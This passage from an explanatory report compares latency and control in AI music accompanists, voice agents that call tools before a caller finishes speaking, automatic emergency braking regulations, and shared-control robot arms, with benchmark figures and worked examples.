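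The musicians were asked to think of ReaLJam working at its best, so these scores probably overstate how well it usually works. They were volunteers from music groups at the researchers' institution, and they were playing live with an AI for the first time. Musicians who are amused by the lack of control for 45 seconds might become frustrated with it over a whole evening.

Six people are also too few to establish the best commit time, or even that there is one. If musicians in general had no preference between two settings, a group of six would still split five to one or more unevenly about 22 per cent of the time. The study does give some reason to let players adjust the commit time, as Scarlatos and colleagues recommend, though a musician who judged each setting from one short performance might have answered differently the next day.

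### Accompanists that listen to sound

ReaLJam and StreamMUSE need notes as data, usually from an electronic keyboard. Several systems from 2026 work directly on audio, so they could also accompany a singer or an acoustic guitar. Generating audio takes more computation than choosing chords, so the program may have to predict much further ahead.

Karchkhadze and Dubnov (2026), in *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance*, connected an audio model to Max/MSP, a program that many musicians use on stage. The model generates bass, drums, guitar or piano in steps of 1.5 seconds, working on one step while the previous one plays. By the time a step is heard, the latest playing the model could use is 1.5 to 3 seconds old, which is three to six beats at 120 beats a minute.

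A full cycle took 981 to 1,434 ms, depending on the computer and the connection. The fastest cycle was for a player in San Diego using a server in Paris, even though it included 377 ms for sending the sound back and forth. A version trained to generate music in fewer passes took 331 to 589 ms. It was fast enough for steps of 0.75 seconds on the same connection, which would halve how far ahead it had to predict. But it matched the other instruments' beat less well than the slower model, and when predicting ahead it did little better than random pairing.

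*LiveBand* (Pasini, Nistal and colleagues, 2026) predicts much less far ahead. It generates audio in 93 ms pieces, each starting 93 ms after the latest input. Each piece took an average of 43.6 ms to compute on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. That leaves about 49 ms for pieces that take longer than average and for the delay of the sound equipment.

LiveBand was compared with the model from *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* on how closely the beats matched (from 0 to 1) and on the COCOLA score.

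| Model | Beat match | COCOLA score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, hearing up to the present | 0.30 | 59.7 |
| Earlier model, predicting 1 s ahead | 0.19 | 54.4 |
| LiveBand, predicting 0.1 s ahead | 0.64 | 65.1 |
| LiveBand, predicting 1 s ahead | 0.60 | 64.3 |
| Original parts | 0.60 | 65.2 |

LiveBand did better when predicting one second ahead than the earlier model did without predicting ahead, so the earlier model's trouble came largely from its training. LiveBand doesn't take its previous output as input, which keeps one mistake from leading to the next. It also learns from a second network that scores whole passages, so a small timing error matters less than whether the part works as music.

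Matching the original parts on these measures doesn't make LiveBand as good as a human player, because closer agreement scores higher on them and musicians don't always play that closely together. In a listening test that 19 people completed, LiveBand scored 3.4 out of 5 for how well it fitted the music, compared with 2.2 for the earlier model and 4.1 for the original parts. It scored 2.6 for sound quality, compared with 3.9 for the original parts. The listeners heard finished recordings, whereas in live playing an odd bass note might change what the human player does next, and LiveBand would have to follow.

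Another approach is to tell the model where the beat is. In *Silent Metronome*, Bretz, Soydaner and Plaat (2026) retrained the earlier model with a continuous signal showing its position within the beat and the bar. This raised the beat match from 0.133 to 0.380, and extra training tasks, such as having the model predict its own later output, raised it to 0.432. A version that received one second of future audio instead of the signal reached only 0.269. Giving the model just the tempo and time signature hardly helped, at 0.141. These scores aren't comparable with those for LiveBand, because the two groups measured them differently.

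Silent Metronome gives the model the timing and has it work out the notes, the reverse of score following. Drums benefited most, reaching 94 per cent of the original parts' beat match, while instruments playing harmony reached 71 per cent. The beat information in this test was perfect because it came from the files used to synthesise the music. A band playing to a click track could supply something similar, but a pianist who slows down for effect couldn't. Bretz and colleagues have not yet tested the model with a player who drifts from the beat, or with the delays of a real system.

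Google's Magenta RealTime 2, released in June 2026, relies more on the person to anticipate. The player holds down a note or chord and the model, which runs on a MacBook, generates a whole ensemble that follows it, according to Google Magenta's *Magenta RealTime 2 (Apps & Plugins)*. AI Beat (2026) reports a delay of about 200 ms between a change in the controls and the response, down from about three seconds in the first version, because the model now works in 40 ms frames instead of two-second chunks. At 120 beats a minute, 200 ms is still two fifths of a beat, so a player who wants the harmony to change on the beat has to press the new chord slightly early.

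The delays these projects report don't all measure the same thing. For a player, the more useful figure is how old the program's information is when its music sounds:

| System | Input | Reported delay | Age of the latest input when the music sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaLJam | Notes | Most replies within 100 ms | About 2 s at 120 beats a minute with four committed beats; far less with none |
| StreamMUSE, cloud server | Notes | About 150 ms, plus time that grows with the length of the request | About 0.45 s on average in its most reliable setting |
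| Karchkhadze and Dubnov | Audio | 331–1,434 ms per cycle | 1.5–3 s |
| LiveBand | Audio | 43.6 ms of computing per step | 0.09–0.19 s |
| Magenta RealTime 2 | Notes, chords and text | About 200 ms | About 0.2 s |

By this measure, ReaLJam at its standard setting is about as far behind the player as Karchkhadze and Dubnov's system, which spends a second or more generating audio. Most of ReaLJam's delay is deliberate, because it gives the pianist time to see the next chord and play something that fits. A faster model would shorten the delay in Karchkhadze and Dubnov's system, but a pianist using ReaLJam would still need time to respond to the chord.

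## Preparing early and holding back what cannot be undone

ReaLJam can keep revising a planned chord until the pianist needs to rely on it. A voice agent can similarly start work while a caller is still talking, because some of its actions, such as looking up flights, commit the caller to nothing. Hooper, Kang and colleagues point out in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) that reasoning and calling other software can add several seconds to a reply. Starting early could therefore noticeably shorten the caller's wait.

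*Speculative tool calling* lets an agent send requests to other software (*tool calls*) before it knows everything the user wants, and correct them later. A call made before the user has finished speaking is a *pre-emptive tool call*.

### Which calls run early

The model receives the transcript in pieces of three or six words. After each piece, it reasons briefly and then calls a tool or pauses. It is allowed to answer only after the user has finished. When more words or a tool result arrive, the system interrupts the model and adds them to the model's input.

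Engineers sort the tools by hand. Tools that only read information, such as a flight search, run immediately, while tools that change something, such as a booking, have to wait. Every call has a number, so the model can replace a waiting call by writing a new one with the same number, or withdraw it by writing "REMOVE" and the number. If a withdrawn search has already run, the system discards the result, unless the model has already read it. It also cancels any call that needed that result.

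The waiting calls can run after the *commit point*, which has two conditions:

- The system has received the last piece of the user's request.
- The model has either made a call with a higher number than any before it, or paused.

Each waiting call then starts as soon as it has the results it depends on. The second condition lets the model edit its plan after reading the user's last words. The system treats a new call or a pause as a sign that the model has finished editing.

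Hooper and colleagues borrowed this design from computer processors, which often start instructions before it is certain the program will need them. A processor can read from memory early, but it keeps each write in a buffer until the instruction is final. If the guess was wrong, it drops the write and the memory is unchanged. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives the same reasoning for agents, which can throw away the result of a wrong read but may not be able to undo a wrong change.

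An agent can prepare its spoken reply in the same way. *Voice-Light* (2026) describes a system that can start drafting a reply within about 160 ms of the user going quiet, but plays none of it until the final transcript is ready. The system keeps the draft if only the punctuation has changed by then, and discards it if any word has changed.

### "New York, no, make that Boston"

Suppose a caller says, "Book me a flight to New York, no, make that Boston." The agent already knows the date and the caller's name, and the transcript arrives in three pieces.

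| Words received | What the model does | What happens to the calls |
|---|---|---|
| "Book me a flight to New York" | Makes call 1, a search for flights to New York, and call 2, a booking for the flight that call 1 finds | The search runs and the booking waits |
| "no, make that" | Removes call 1 and pauses | The system discards the New York results and cancels the booking |
| "Boston" (end of request) | Makes call 3, a search for flights to Boston, and call 4, a booking for the flight that call 3 finds | Call 3 triggers the commit point; the search runs, followed by the booking |

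The early start saves no time here, because the agent can't search for flights to Boston until it hears the last word. Starting early would have helped if the caller had said, "Book me a flight to Boston, and I'd like a window seat if there is one," because the agent could have searched during the second half of the sentence.

The order of the model's edits matters. Suppose "no, make that Boston" had arrived as a single final piece, and the model had added the Boston search before removing the New York booking. Under the rule as Hooper and colleagues describe it, the new call's higher number would trigger the commit point and release the New York booking.

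The timing of transcript checks also matters. The system in *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) looks for possible searches after six words, after every five more, and at any pause longer than 300 ms. In the flight request, the sixth word is "New" and the eleventh is "Boston", so a caller who made the correction without pausing would never trigger a search for New York.

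Some of the earlier work is still useful after a correction. If the agent had also looked up the caller's passport details, it would still need them for Boston. *RASSG* (2026) focuses on deciding which early calls to cancel when time is limited.

### How much time it saves

Hooper and colleagues compared agents that started working before the user finished a request with agents that waited for the whole request. The tasks included answering questions that needed several searches and carrying out requests with a laptop assistant's tools.

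| Model and task | Accuracy when waiting | Accuracy when starting early | Delay when waiting | Delay when starting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, searches | 71.6% | 71.0% | 4.5 s | 3.6 s |
| OpenAI Realtime, assistant | 54.9% | 53.2% | 7.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B, searches | 68.6% | 67.5% | 2.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B, assistant | 65.6% | 62.1% | 4.1 s | 2.5 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B, searches | 70.4% | 68.7% | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |
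| Llama-3.2-3B, assistant | 66.8% | 65.2% | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B, assistant, natural speech | 22.0% | 13.6% | 9.3 s | 14.3 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B, assistant, natural speech | 19.2% | 15.3% | 5.6 s | 9.3 s |

In the first six rows, starting early made the agents 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast and lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Those tests used written requests, with timings taken from synthetic speech. The two small models needed special training on simulated conversations.

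The last two rows come from 177 requests that 24 people spoke aloud, with hesitations and changes of mind. The method did worst on these requests, although they are the kind of speech it would have to handle in use. Starting early made the agents both slower and less accurate, partly because the models got stuck repeating actions. Hooper and colleagues reported natural-speech results only for the small models, so a stronger model might cope better, and they measured the delays on only ten requests.

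### Testing agents on hesitant speech

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, tested larger commercial systems on 100 recordings of 12 people, mostly made with ordinary built-in microphones. They labelled five kinds of disfluency:

- fillers, such as "um"
- silent pauses
- hesitations, which combine fillers with repeated words
- false starts, in which the speaker drops one request for another
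- self-corrections, which change a detail, as in the flight request

The tasks covered travel, finance, housing and online shopping, and some needed several tool calls. The tools were local stand-ins that replied instantly. A system completed a task only if it called exactly the expected tools and got every detail right.

Five of the six systems work directly from speech. The sixth, the "cascaded" system, transcribes speech with Whisper, passes the transcript to GPT-4o, and sends GPT-4o's output to a speech synthesiser.

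| System | Tasks completed | Self-corrections completed | Pre-emptive tool calls | Interruptions | Average delay before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 58.8% | 10.8% | 13.5% | 6.9 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35.3% | 16.9% | 19.2% | 4.3 s |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47.1% | 17.9% | 14.1% | 7.3 s |
| Cascaded | 45% | 17.6% | Not reported | 33.0% | 10.1 s |
| Grok | 43% | 29.4% | 41.6% | 25.5% | 6.7 s |
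| Ultravox | 41% | 35.3% | 23.2% | 47.9% | 8.4 s |

The self-correction scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, so they seem to be based on 17 recordings, although Lin and colleagues count 21 such tasks. If so, GPT-Realtime completed ten and Gemini Live 2.5 completed eight, a difference too small to rank them. GPT-Realtime scored about the same on self-corrections as on the whole test, while the other five systems scored 2 to 27 points lower on self-corrections than on the whole test.

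In one recording, the caller changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.3 seconds before the caller finished. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.6 seconds after the caller finished and got both details right. But waiting doesn't help if the correction never reaches the model. The cascaded system searched 1.8 seconds after the caller finished and still used Rome, because Whisper had finalised the transcript before the correction.

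Lin and colleagues conclude that early tool use and early speech are separate behaviours. Grok made the most pre-emptive tool calls but interrupted about half as often as Ultravox, because it usually worked silently while the user talked. Ultravox tended to speak first, with phrases such as "Let me check on that", and call its tools later. In the Milan recording, Ultravox searched for the right city, but it had already interrupted with an unrelated promise to update the caller's passport number.

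Their figures don't really support their stronger claim that pre-emptive calls don't predict interruptions. The two systems with the most pre-emptive calls also interrupted the most, and the system with the fewest interrupted the least. With only five systems this could be chance, but a designer shouldn't assume that the two are unrelated. Still, Grok shows that a system can do a lot of early work without talking over the user as much as Ultravox does.

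Working silently is also risky, because the caller won't know whether the agent has booked anything. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken response in 22 of the 100 recordings, and it had called tools in about 19 of those.

Two features of the test count against early work. Because the tools reply instantly, a head start saves less time than it would with a real airline. The strict scoring may also fail a system that searched for New York, dropped the result and correctly booked Boston, so the self-correction scores don't show how often a system would have booked the wrong flight. For this reason, Hooper and colleagues judged only the final answer or outcome.

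### Scores of newer systems

Several teams have since used the same recordings. Thinking Machines Lab tested several rival models and its own, with its background model switched on. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pairs a full-duplex model with a text model that calls the tools. The pair spoke before the user had finished in 51 per cent of cases, often just to say something like "Okay, I am here", but the tool call that followed usually covered the whole request. *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair that interrupted in 73.7 per cent of cases. NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) uses a single model to talk and call tools.

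*Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of early work with waiting. A model may never finish writing a call if new words keep interrupting it, so the paper's system starts a fresh run of the model every half second, with up to two runs at a time, and lets each run finish. When the user stops, a second model checks the completed work against the whole request, reuses what still applies and makes any missing calls.

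| System | Tasks completed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-Speech, a pipeline that waits, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Thinking Machines Lab's model | 68% | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Heartbeat Thinking, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, given complete turns | 65% | Hu and colleagues |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 52–58%, depending on how long it reasons | Thinking Machines Lab |
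| Qwen 3.5 Omni | 50% | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Full-duplex model with a text model | 48% | Hu and colleagues |
| Context Spanning | 47% | Go and colleagues |
| NemotronLabs VoiceChat | 33% | *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* |

GPT-Realtime scored 60 per cent in the original test, 61 per cent when Hu and colleagues tested it, and 55 per cent when Thinking Machines Lab did, so a five-point gap between different teams' results means little. Thinking Machines Lab reported only overall scores, so it is unclear whether its model also handles self-corrections better.

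A pipeline that waits for the end of the request scored highest. With the same model writing the replies, Heartbeat Thinking completed 10 fewer tasks per hundred, but its answers began 4.4 seconds after the user stopped, versus about 8.1 seconds for the fastest pipeline that waited. With two other models writing the replies, it completed 3 and 14 fewer tasks than the best pipeline.

In 4 per cent of recordings, the system called the tools with the right details but then based its answer on wrong or outdated results. For example, an agent that searches for fares to both New York and Boston can read out the New York fare to a user who wants Boston, even if it has booked nothing.

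### Remembering the new value

An agent may also need the corrected detail later in the call. *DuplexLedger* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,094 conversations in Chinese and English. Users stated facts, changed some of them, and later asked questions such as what the current value was. Pauses, interruptions and remarks to other people made it harder to tell which facts counted.

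The best of five full-duplex models gave the latest value 25.5 per cent of the time, and the others did so between 2 and 12 per cent of the time. The models gave the old value in only 0.3 to 3.4 per cent of cases and mostly failed to recover either value clearly. An agent with this weakness would be more likely to lose the caller's new destination, Boston, than to keep the old one, New York. The models also accepted details they should have ignored, such as remarks to somebody else, at rates from 14 to 80 per cent.

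These results don't conflict with the booking search for Rome. In that search, the agent acted before it heard the correction, so it had only the old value. Li and colleagues asked their questions after the correction. They tested memory with synthetic speech and invented dialogue, and the models made no tool calls.

Li and colleagues then gave one model a separate record of facts. When the user replaces a value, the record keeps the old one for checking but gives the model only the new one. This raised the model's score from 4.1 to 8.7 per cent, but in the conversations with interruptions the score fell from 3.8 to 2.9 per cent.

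### Where the read/write split falls short

A search can do harm even if it changes nothing. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent working ahead might also search for available apartments, eviction law and personal loans. The agent's answer uses only its search on tenant law, but the other services have already logged its guesses about the user's troubles, and it can't take them back.

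The experiment measured the leak by showing another AI model what outside services had received and asking it to pick the user's hidden sensitive topic from a list. In 30 constructed tasks, the model was right 44 per cent of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97 per cent when the agent also searched ahead. Allowing only read-only tools, as Hooper and colleagues do, left the figure at 97 per cent. Rewriting sensitive searches in general terms before sending them cut it to 53 per cent. The experiment didn't measure whether the vaguer searches made the agent's answers worse.

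Early searches can also cost money, even when the agent never uses the results. In the same study, the agent abandoned 82 to 89 per cent of its speculative calls, so it made between 5.6 and 9 calls for each one it used. An agent that searches only for things the user has mentioned should waste far fewer calls than one that guesses at several possible next steps.

Some tools that look read-only also change things. If a flight search also held a seat for ten minutes, a search for New York that the assistant started and then dropped could stop another customer from buying that seat. An engineer who classified the tool as read-only because of its name would let it run early.

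The split can also be too strict, because it holds back every change, including those that are easy to reverse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels tools by whether they only calculate, read, make a correctable change, or make a permanent one. *SPECMEM* (2026) lets a change run early if the system can buffer it or make up for it afterwards, and *AOSpec* (2026) does so if the system can isolate the effects and reverse them. An agent could then book a ticket early if cancellation is free, because a wrong guess does less harm when it can be undone. Someone else may still miss out on the seat before the agent cancels.

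A more basic weakness of the commit point is that it relies on knowing when the user has finished. A processor can eventually determine for certain whether it needed an instruction, but a voice agent has only its end-of-turn detector. If the detector mistakes a pause after "New York" for the end, the agent can make the booking before it hears "no". Even a perfect detector wouldn't help a caller who finishes, thinks for two seconds and says, "Actually, Boston." Hooper and colleagues describe the waiting calls as held for "final confirmation", but neither of their two conditions requires the user to confirm anything.

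*Small agents should know what their tools do* instead requires the user to approve a proposal before any permanent change. That protects a caller who has second thoughts, but it takes time. Suppose the agent needs four seconds to say, "The nine o'clock to Boston is 180 dollars. Shall I book it?" With the caller's answer and the agent's next reply, the exchange takes at least five seconds, which is more than the 0.9 to 3.2 seconds saved by starting early in the tests with OpenAI's model.

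The early search still lets the agent ask its question sooner. For a booking that is cheap to cancel, the agent could skip the question, say "Booking the nine o'clock to Boston", and wait a moment before sending the request. The caller could then object, as long as the agent was still listening. NemotronLabs VoiceChat doesn't let users interrupt while a tool is running, so with that system the caller would have to object before the tool started.

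## Sharing control with a driver

A voice agent can hold a booking until the caller approves it, but a car closing on a stopped van can't wait for approval, because waiting uses up the distance it needs to stop. The usual solution is *automatic emergency braking*, which leaves the driving to the driver until a crash is close and then brakes hard. Designers of such a system have to work out the longest it can wait before braking.

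### The last moment to brake

Engineers measure how close a crash is by *time to collision*, the distance to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. In the earlier example, the car is doing 50 km/h and a stopped van is 40 metres ahead, so the time to collision is 2.9 seconds. If the van were moving off at 20 km/h, the closing speed would be 30 km/h and the time 4.8 seconds. The calculation assumes that neither vehicle will change speed or direction, so it includes a crude prediction that the driver will do nothing.

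At its original speed *v*, a car would cover its stopping distance, *v*²/2*a* for a deceleration of *a*, in *v*/2*a* seconds. That is therefore the latest time to collision at which braking can still prevent the crash. The time grows with speed. Swerving is different, because moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes √(2 × 2/5), or 0.89 seconds, at any speed. (This leaves out the time needed to turn the wheel, and the next lane has to be empty.)

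With the same braking force as in the earlier example, 8 metres per second squared, the figures for a stationary van are:

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve | Impact speed if the car brakes only at the last moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.52 s | 0.89 s | No impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.87 s | 0.89 s | No impact |
| 80 km/h | 1.39 s | 0.89 s | 48 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.74 s | 0.89 s | 70 km/h |

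Up to about 50 km/h, the car can wait to brake until the driver can no longer steer away, and still stop in time. At 100 km/h, it has to start braking 0.85 seconds before that point, so a driver who was about to change lanes gets an unnecessary emergency stop. Delaying the brakes would avoid this, but a driver who was looking at a phone would then crash at 70 km/h.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 152 and the US standard FMVSS 127 settle this trade-off differently. Regulation 152 covers cars and vans in countries that apply it. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces its text and would apply it to new models from November 2027. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 and amended it that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*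 (2024).

| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which the system must work for a vehicle ahead | 10–60 km/h | 10–145 km/h |
| Result required in tests | No contact up to about 40 km/h; from 60 km/h, a car may still hit a stationary one at 35 km/h | No contact, at test speeds up to 100 km/h |
| Failed test runs | One repeat if one of two runs fails | No repeats |
| Warning | At least two of sound, light and touch | Sound and light |
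| Switching the system off | Allowed at up to 10 km/h, with two deliberate actions; it comes back on at the next start | No manual control for this purpose alone |
| Unneeded braking | The maker explains its approach to four situations and supplies evidence | Two track tests |

The impact speeds permitted by the UN rule let carmakers defer to the driver. With the braking force used above, a car travelling at 60 km/h could start braking 0.69 seconds before the expected impact and still hit the target at no more than 35 km/h. By then the driver would have missed the last chance to swerve, so the system would seldom interfere with a driver who had a plan to avoid the collision. The US standard requires a car travelling at 80 km/h to avoid a stationary car, so it must start braking 1.39 seconds before the expected impact, half a second before the driver's last chance to swerve.

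Under the UN rule, a car going too fast for braking alone to prevent a crash must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking begins. If the car can't detect the danger that early, it must warn them by the time braking begins. Because 0.8 seconds is little time to notice a warning, look up and move a foot, some drivers will feel the brakes before they react.

The driver must also be able to interrupt the warning and the braking. Any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency can do this, such as pressing the accelerator hard or using the indicator. Carmakers choose which actions their systems accept, and have to list them. Accelerating doesn't prove awareness, though, because a driver who panics can press the wrong pedal.

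The four situations for unneeded braking are ones in which an alert driver is in no danger:

- turning across the path of an oncoming car that has stopped to make its own turn
- following a car that slows down and turns off
- taking a tight bend with a person or vehicle just beyond the barrier
- changing lanes before a roadworks sign

On the bend, the time to collision falls to 1.1 seconds or less at about 21 km/h. A car at that speed can still stop if it brakes 0.36 seconds before impact, so there is time to see whether the driver will follow the road. At 80 km/h, braking 1.1 seconds before impact would be too late. A single time-to-collision threshold for all speeds would therefore cause needless braking on the bend or late braking on a fast road.

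The US tests check for two common causes of confusion. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches, and between two parked cars. The system must add less than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared) in each case. Passing two tests on a track is weak evidence that the system won't brake for bridges, shadows, signs and other things it may mistake for obstacles.

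### The US deadline in late 2026

Carmakers have objected mainly to the rule that a car must avoid contact on every run. They asked for contact to be allowed below 10 km/h, or for a pass mark such as five runs out of seven. Their trade association supported this with tests of three cars in which the time to collision when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car set to brake at the last possible moment would hit the van at about 21 km/h if it braked 0.15 seconds late. A maker whose car has to pass every run must therefore set the brakes to come on earlier than the table suggests, which makes needless stops more likely.

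NHTSA rejected both requests. It pointed out that the standard doesn't prescribe when the brakes come on, and that cars were improving quickly. Between the 2023 and 2024 model years, the share of cars that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h on every run rose from 10 to 56 per cent.

The regulator has since become less confident. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The regulator also asked the public for data on false braking and its dangers. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it put road users at risk (Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic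 Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. The carmakers' association has also challenged the standard in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported in April that the case had been on hold since February 2025.

Nearly all new American cars have emergency braking anyway, because 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit it. They have now met the pledge's last target, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, an insurers' research institute. The pledge required much less than the standard does. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

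### Crashes prevented and needless stops

Even these early systems prevented many crashes. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports to compare cars with and without them. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 50 per cent less often, and crashes of this kind that caused injuries were 56 per cent less frequent. A warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 27 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore came from braking without waiting for the driver.

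A later analysis by a partnership of carmakers and the US government, *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), found a similar effect. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes grew from 46 per cent for 2015–17 models to 52 per cent for 2021–23 models. Braking for pedestrians reduced the relevant crashes by only 9 per cent. NHTSA forecasts that its standard will save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

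The harm from needless stops is harder to measure. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The cars were using driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, so emergency braking may not have been the cause. Another NHTSA investigation covered about 250,000 Freightliner lorries and 18 complaints that the emergency brakes had come on with nothing in the road, according to Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*.

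France raised the problem at a UN working group in September 2025. UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records that the French authorities had received hundreds of reports, and that the French representative also drew lessons from a fatal crash in Paris. The carmakers' representative replied that a driver can cancel unwanted braking with the accelerator, and doubted that the braking rules were the main cause of the Paris crash, noting that the car had been doing 140 km/h in a city. The group agreed to hold a workshop on the data in January 2026.

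Complaints are a poor way to estimate how often the systems brake needlessly. Eighteen complaints among 250,000 lorries is about one per 14,000, but most drivers who get an unexplained jolt probably never report it, and some who do may have failed to notice a real hazard. Crash statistics are more reliable because police record crashes whether or not the driver blames the car. They show a large overall benefit, which is a good reason to keep the systems, but it doesn't follow that braking even earlier would be better. Once most avoidable crashes have been prevented, braking each additional tenth of a second earlier prevents fewer crashes than the last and brakes for more drivers who were about to steer away.

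The UN rule's introduction also warns against false braking so frequent that it encourages drivers to switch the system off. A driver who does so loses its protection until the car is next started, when the system comes back on, and may then switch it off again. In some cars, turning off stability control also turns off emergency braking. The current text of the rule requires two deliberate actions for this, so that drivers don't do it by accident. UNECE's *UN R152* (2026) proposes the same requirement for older versions of the regulation.

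### Predicting what the driver will do

A car could avoid some needless stops if it could detect that the driver had seen the van and was about to go round it. Drivers usually look before they steer, so a camera pointed at the driver can provide evidence of this before the car changes course.

*Recurrent Neural Networks for Driver Activity Anticipation via Sensory-Fusion Architecture* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that tracks the driver's face and head with one camera and the road with another, and combines these with the car's speed and a map. After each new piece of evidence, it estimates the probability of a left or right turn, a left or right lane change, or driving straight on. It announces a manoeuvre once its probability passes a threshold. Training penalised mistakes more heavily as the manoeuvre approached, so uncertain early estimates incurred little penalty.

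The recordings covered 1,180 miles of ordinary driving by ten people. On average, the system predicted a manoeuvre 3.5 seconds before it began. Its predictions were correct 90.5 per cent of the time, and it predicted 87.4 per cent of the manoeuvres drivers made. At 50 km/h, the car covers 49 metres in 3.5 seconds, so a prediction that early would arrive before the van in the example was 40 metres away.

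Head movement seems to be more useful than gaze direction for predicting a lane change. In *On the Roles of Eye Gaze and Head Dynamics in Predicting Driver's Intent to Change Lanes*, Doshi and Trivedi (2009) tested the same predictor with different combinations of evidence from real driving. Three seconds before a lane change, it did significantly better with head movement than with gaze. Drivers glance at mirrors and other cars all the time, but they may turn their heads mostly when they are thinking of changing lanes. Turning the steering wheel is stronger evidence than either, but it comes when the manoeuvre is already starting.

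These lead times come from planned manoeuvres in normal traffic. A driver who looks up, sees the van and swerves may not check a mirror first, and nobody can predict the swerve 3.5 seconds ahead if the driver decides on it only one second before.

Even an accurate prediction that the driver will steer away gives the car only limited reason to delay braking. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is 1.74 seconds from the van and estimates a 90 per cent chance that the driver will steer away. Under the threshold described earlier, it should still brake if a crash would be more than nine times as bad as a needless stop, and at that speed it nearly always would be. Such predictions are more useful for deciding when to warn the driver. The car could sound an early alarm for a driver who is looking down and stay quiet for one who has just checked the next lane.

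### Mixing the two commands

Emergency braking switches from the driver's command to the machine's almost at once. The alternative is *shared control*, in which both act on the same steering or movement at the same time. An *arbitration* rule then sets how much each command counts. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) gave the idea its standard form in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, which concerned people operating robot arms:

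executed command = (1 − *α*) × human's command + *α* × machine's command

The weight *α* runs from 0, where the human has full control, to 1, where the machine does. It rises as the machine becomes more confident about the person's goal. Suppose a driver turns the front wheels 2° to the left to pass the van, and the machine calculates that 6° is needed. With *α* at 0.25, the wheels turn 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6, or 3°. At 0.75 they turn 5°. The machine strengthens a response that is correct but too weak, and adds more as its confidence rises.

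Blending works badly when there are two good ways round an obstacle, such as a van. If the driver steers 4° left and the machine 4° right, equal weights give 0°, and the car drives straight into the van. Either command would have been safe alone. A designer can't solve this by choosing a better fixed weight, because any weight near the middle gives only a slight turn one way or the other. The machine has to detect the disagreement and steer the same way as the driver, or either the driver or the machine has to take over.

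Drivers don't yet steer this way in ordinary cars, and most of the experiments come from robotics.

### Two robot arms

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, built a robot arm that helps a person with a joystick to pick up objects. A camera on the arm finds the objects, and the program scores each as a possible goal:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × *e*^(−distance)

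Agreement is 1 if the person pushes the joystick straight towards the object and −1 if they push it straight away. Distance is how far the arm is from the object. The object with the highest score becomes the assumed goal, and its score sets the machine's weight. If the person switches from pushing straight towards an object to pushing straight away from it, its score falls by 0.6. But when the arm is almost touching an object, the score stays near 0.4 even if the person is pulling away.

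The weight on the machine's command never exceeds 0.8, because earlier studies found that people like to stay in control and be able to correct the robot. If the person lets go of the joystick, the arm continues towards the goal at up to 80 per cent of the machine's command. Even with this cap, the person may be unable to overrule the machine. When the weight is 0.8 and the two commands point in opposite directions, the person's command must be more than four times as large as the machine's to overcome it. If the joystick is already at its limit, the person can't do this and has to rely on the machine's confidence falling.

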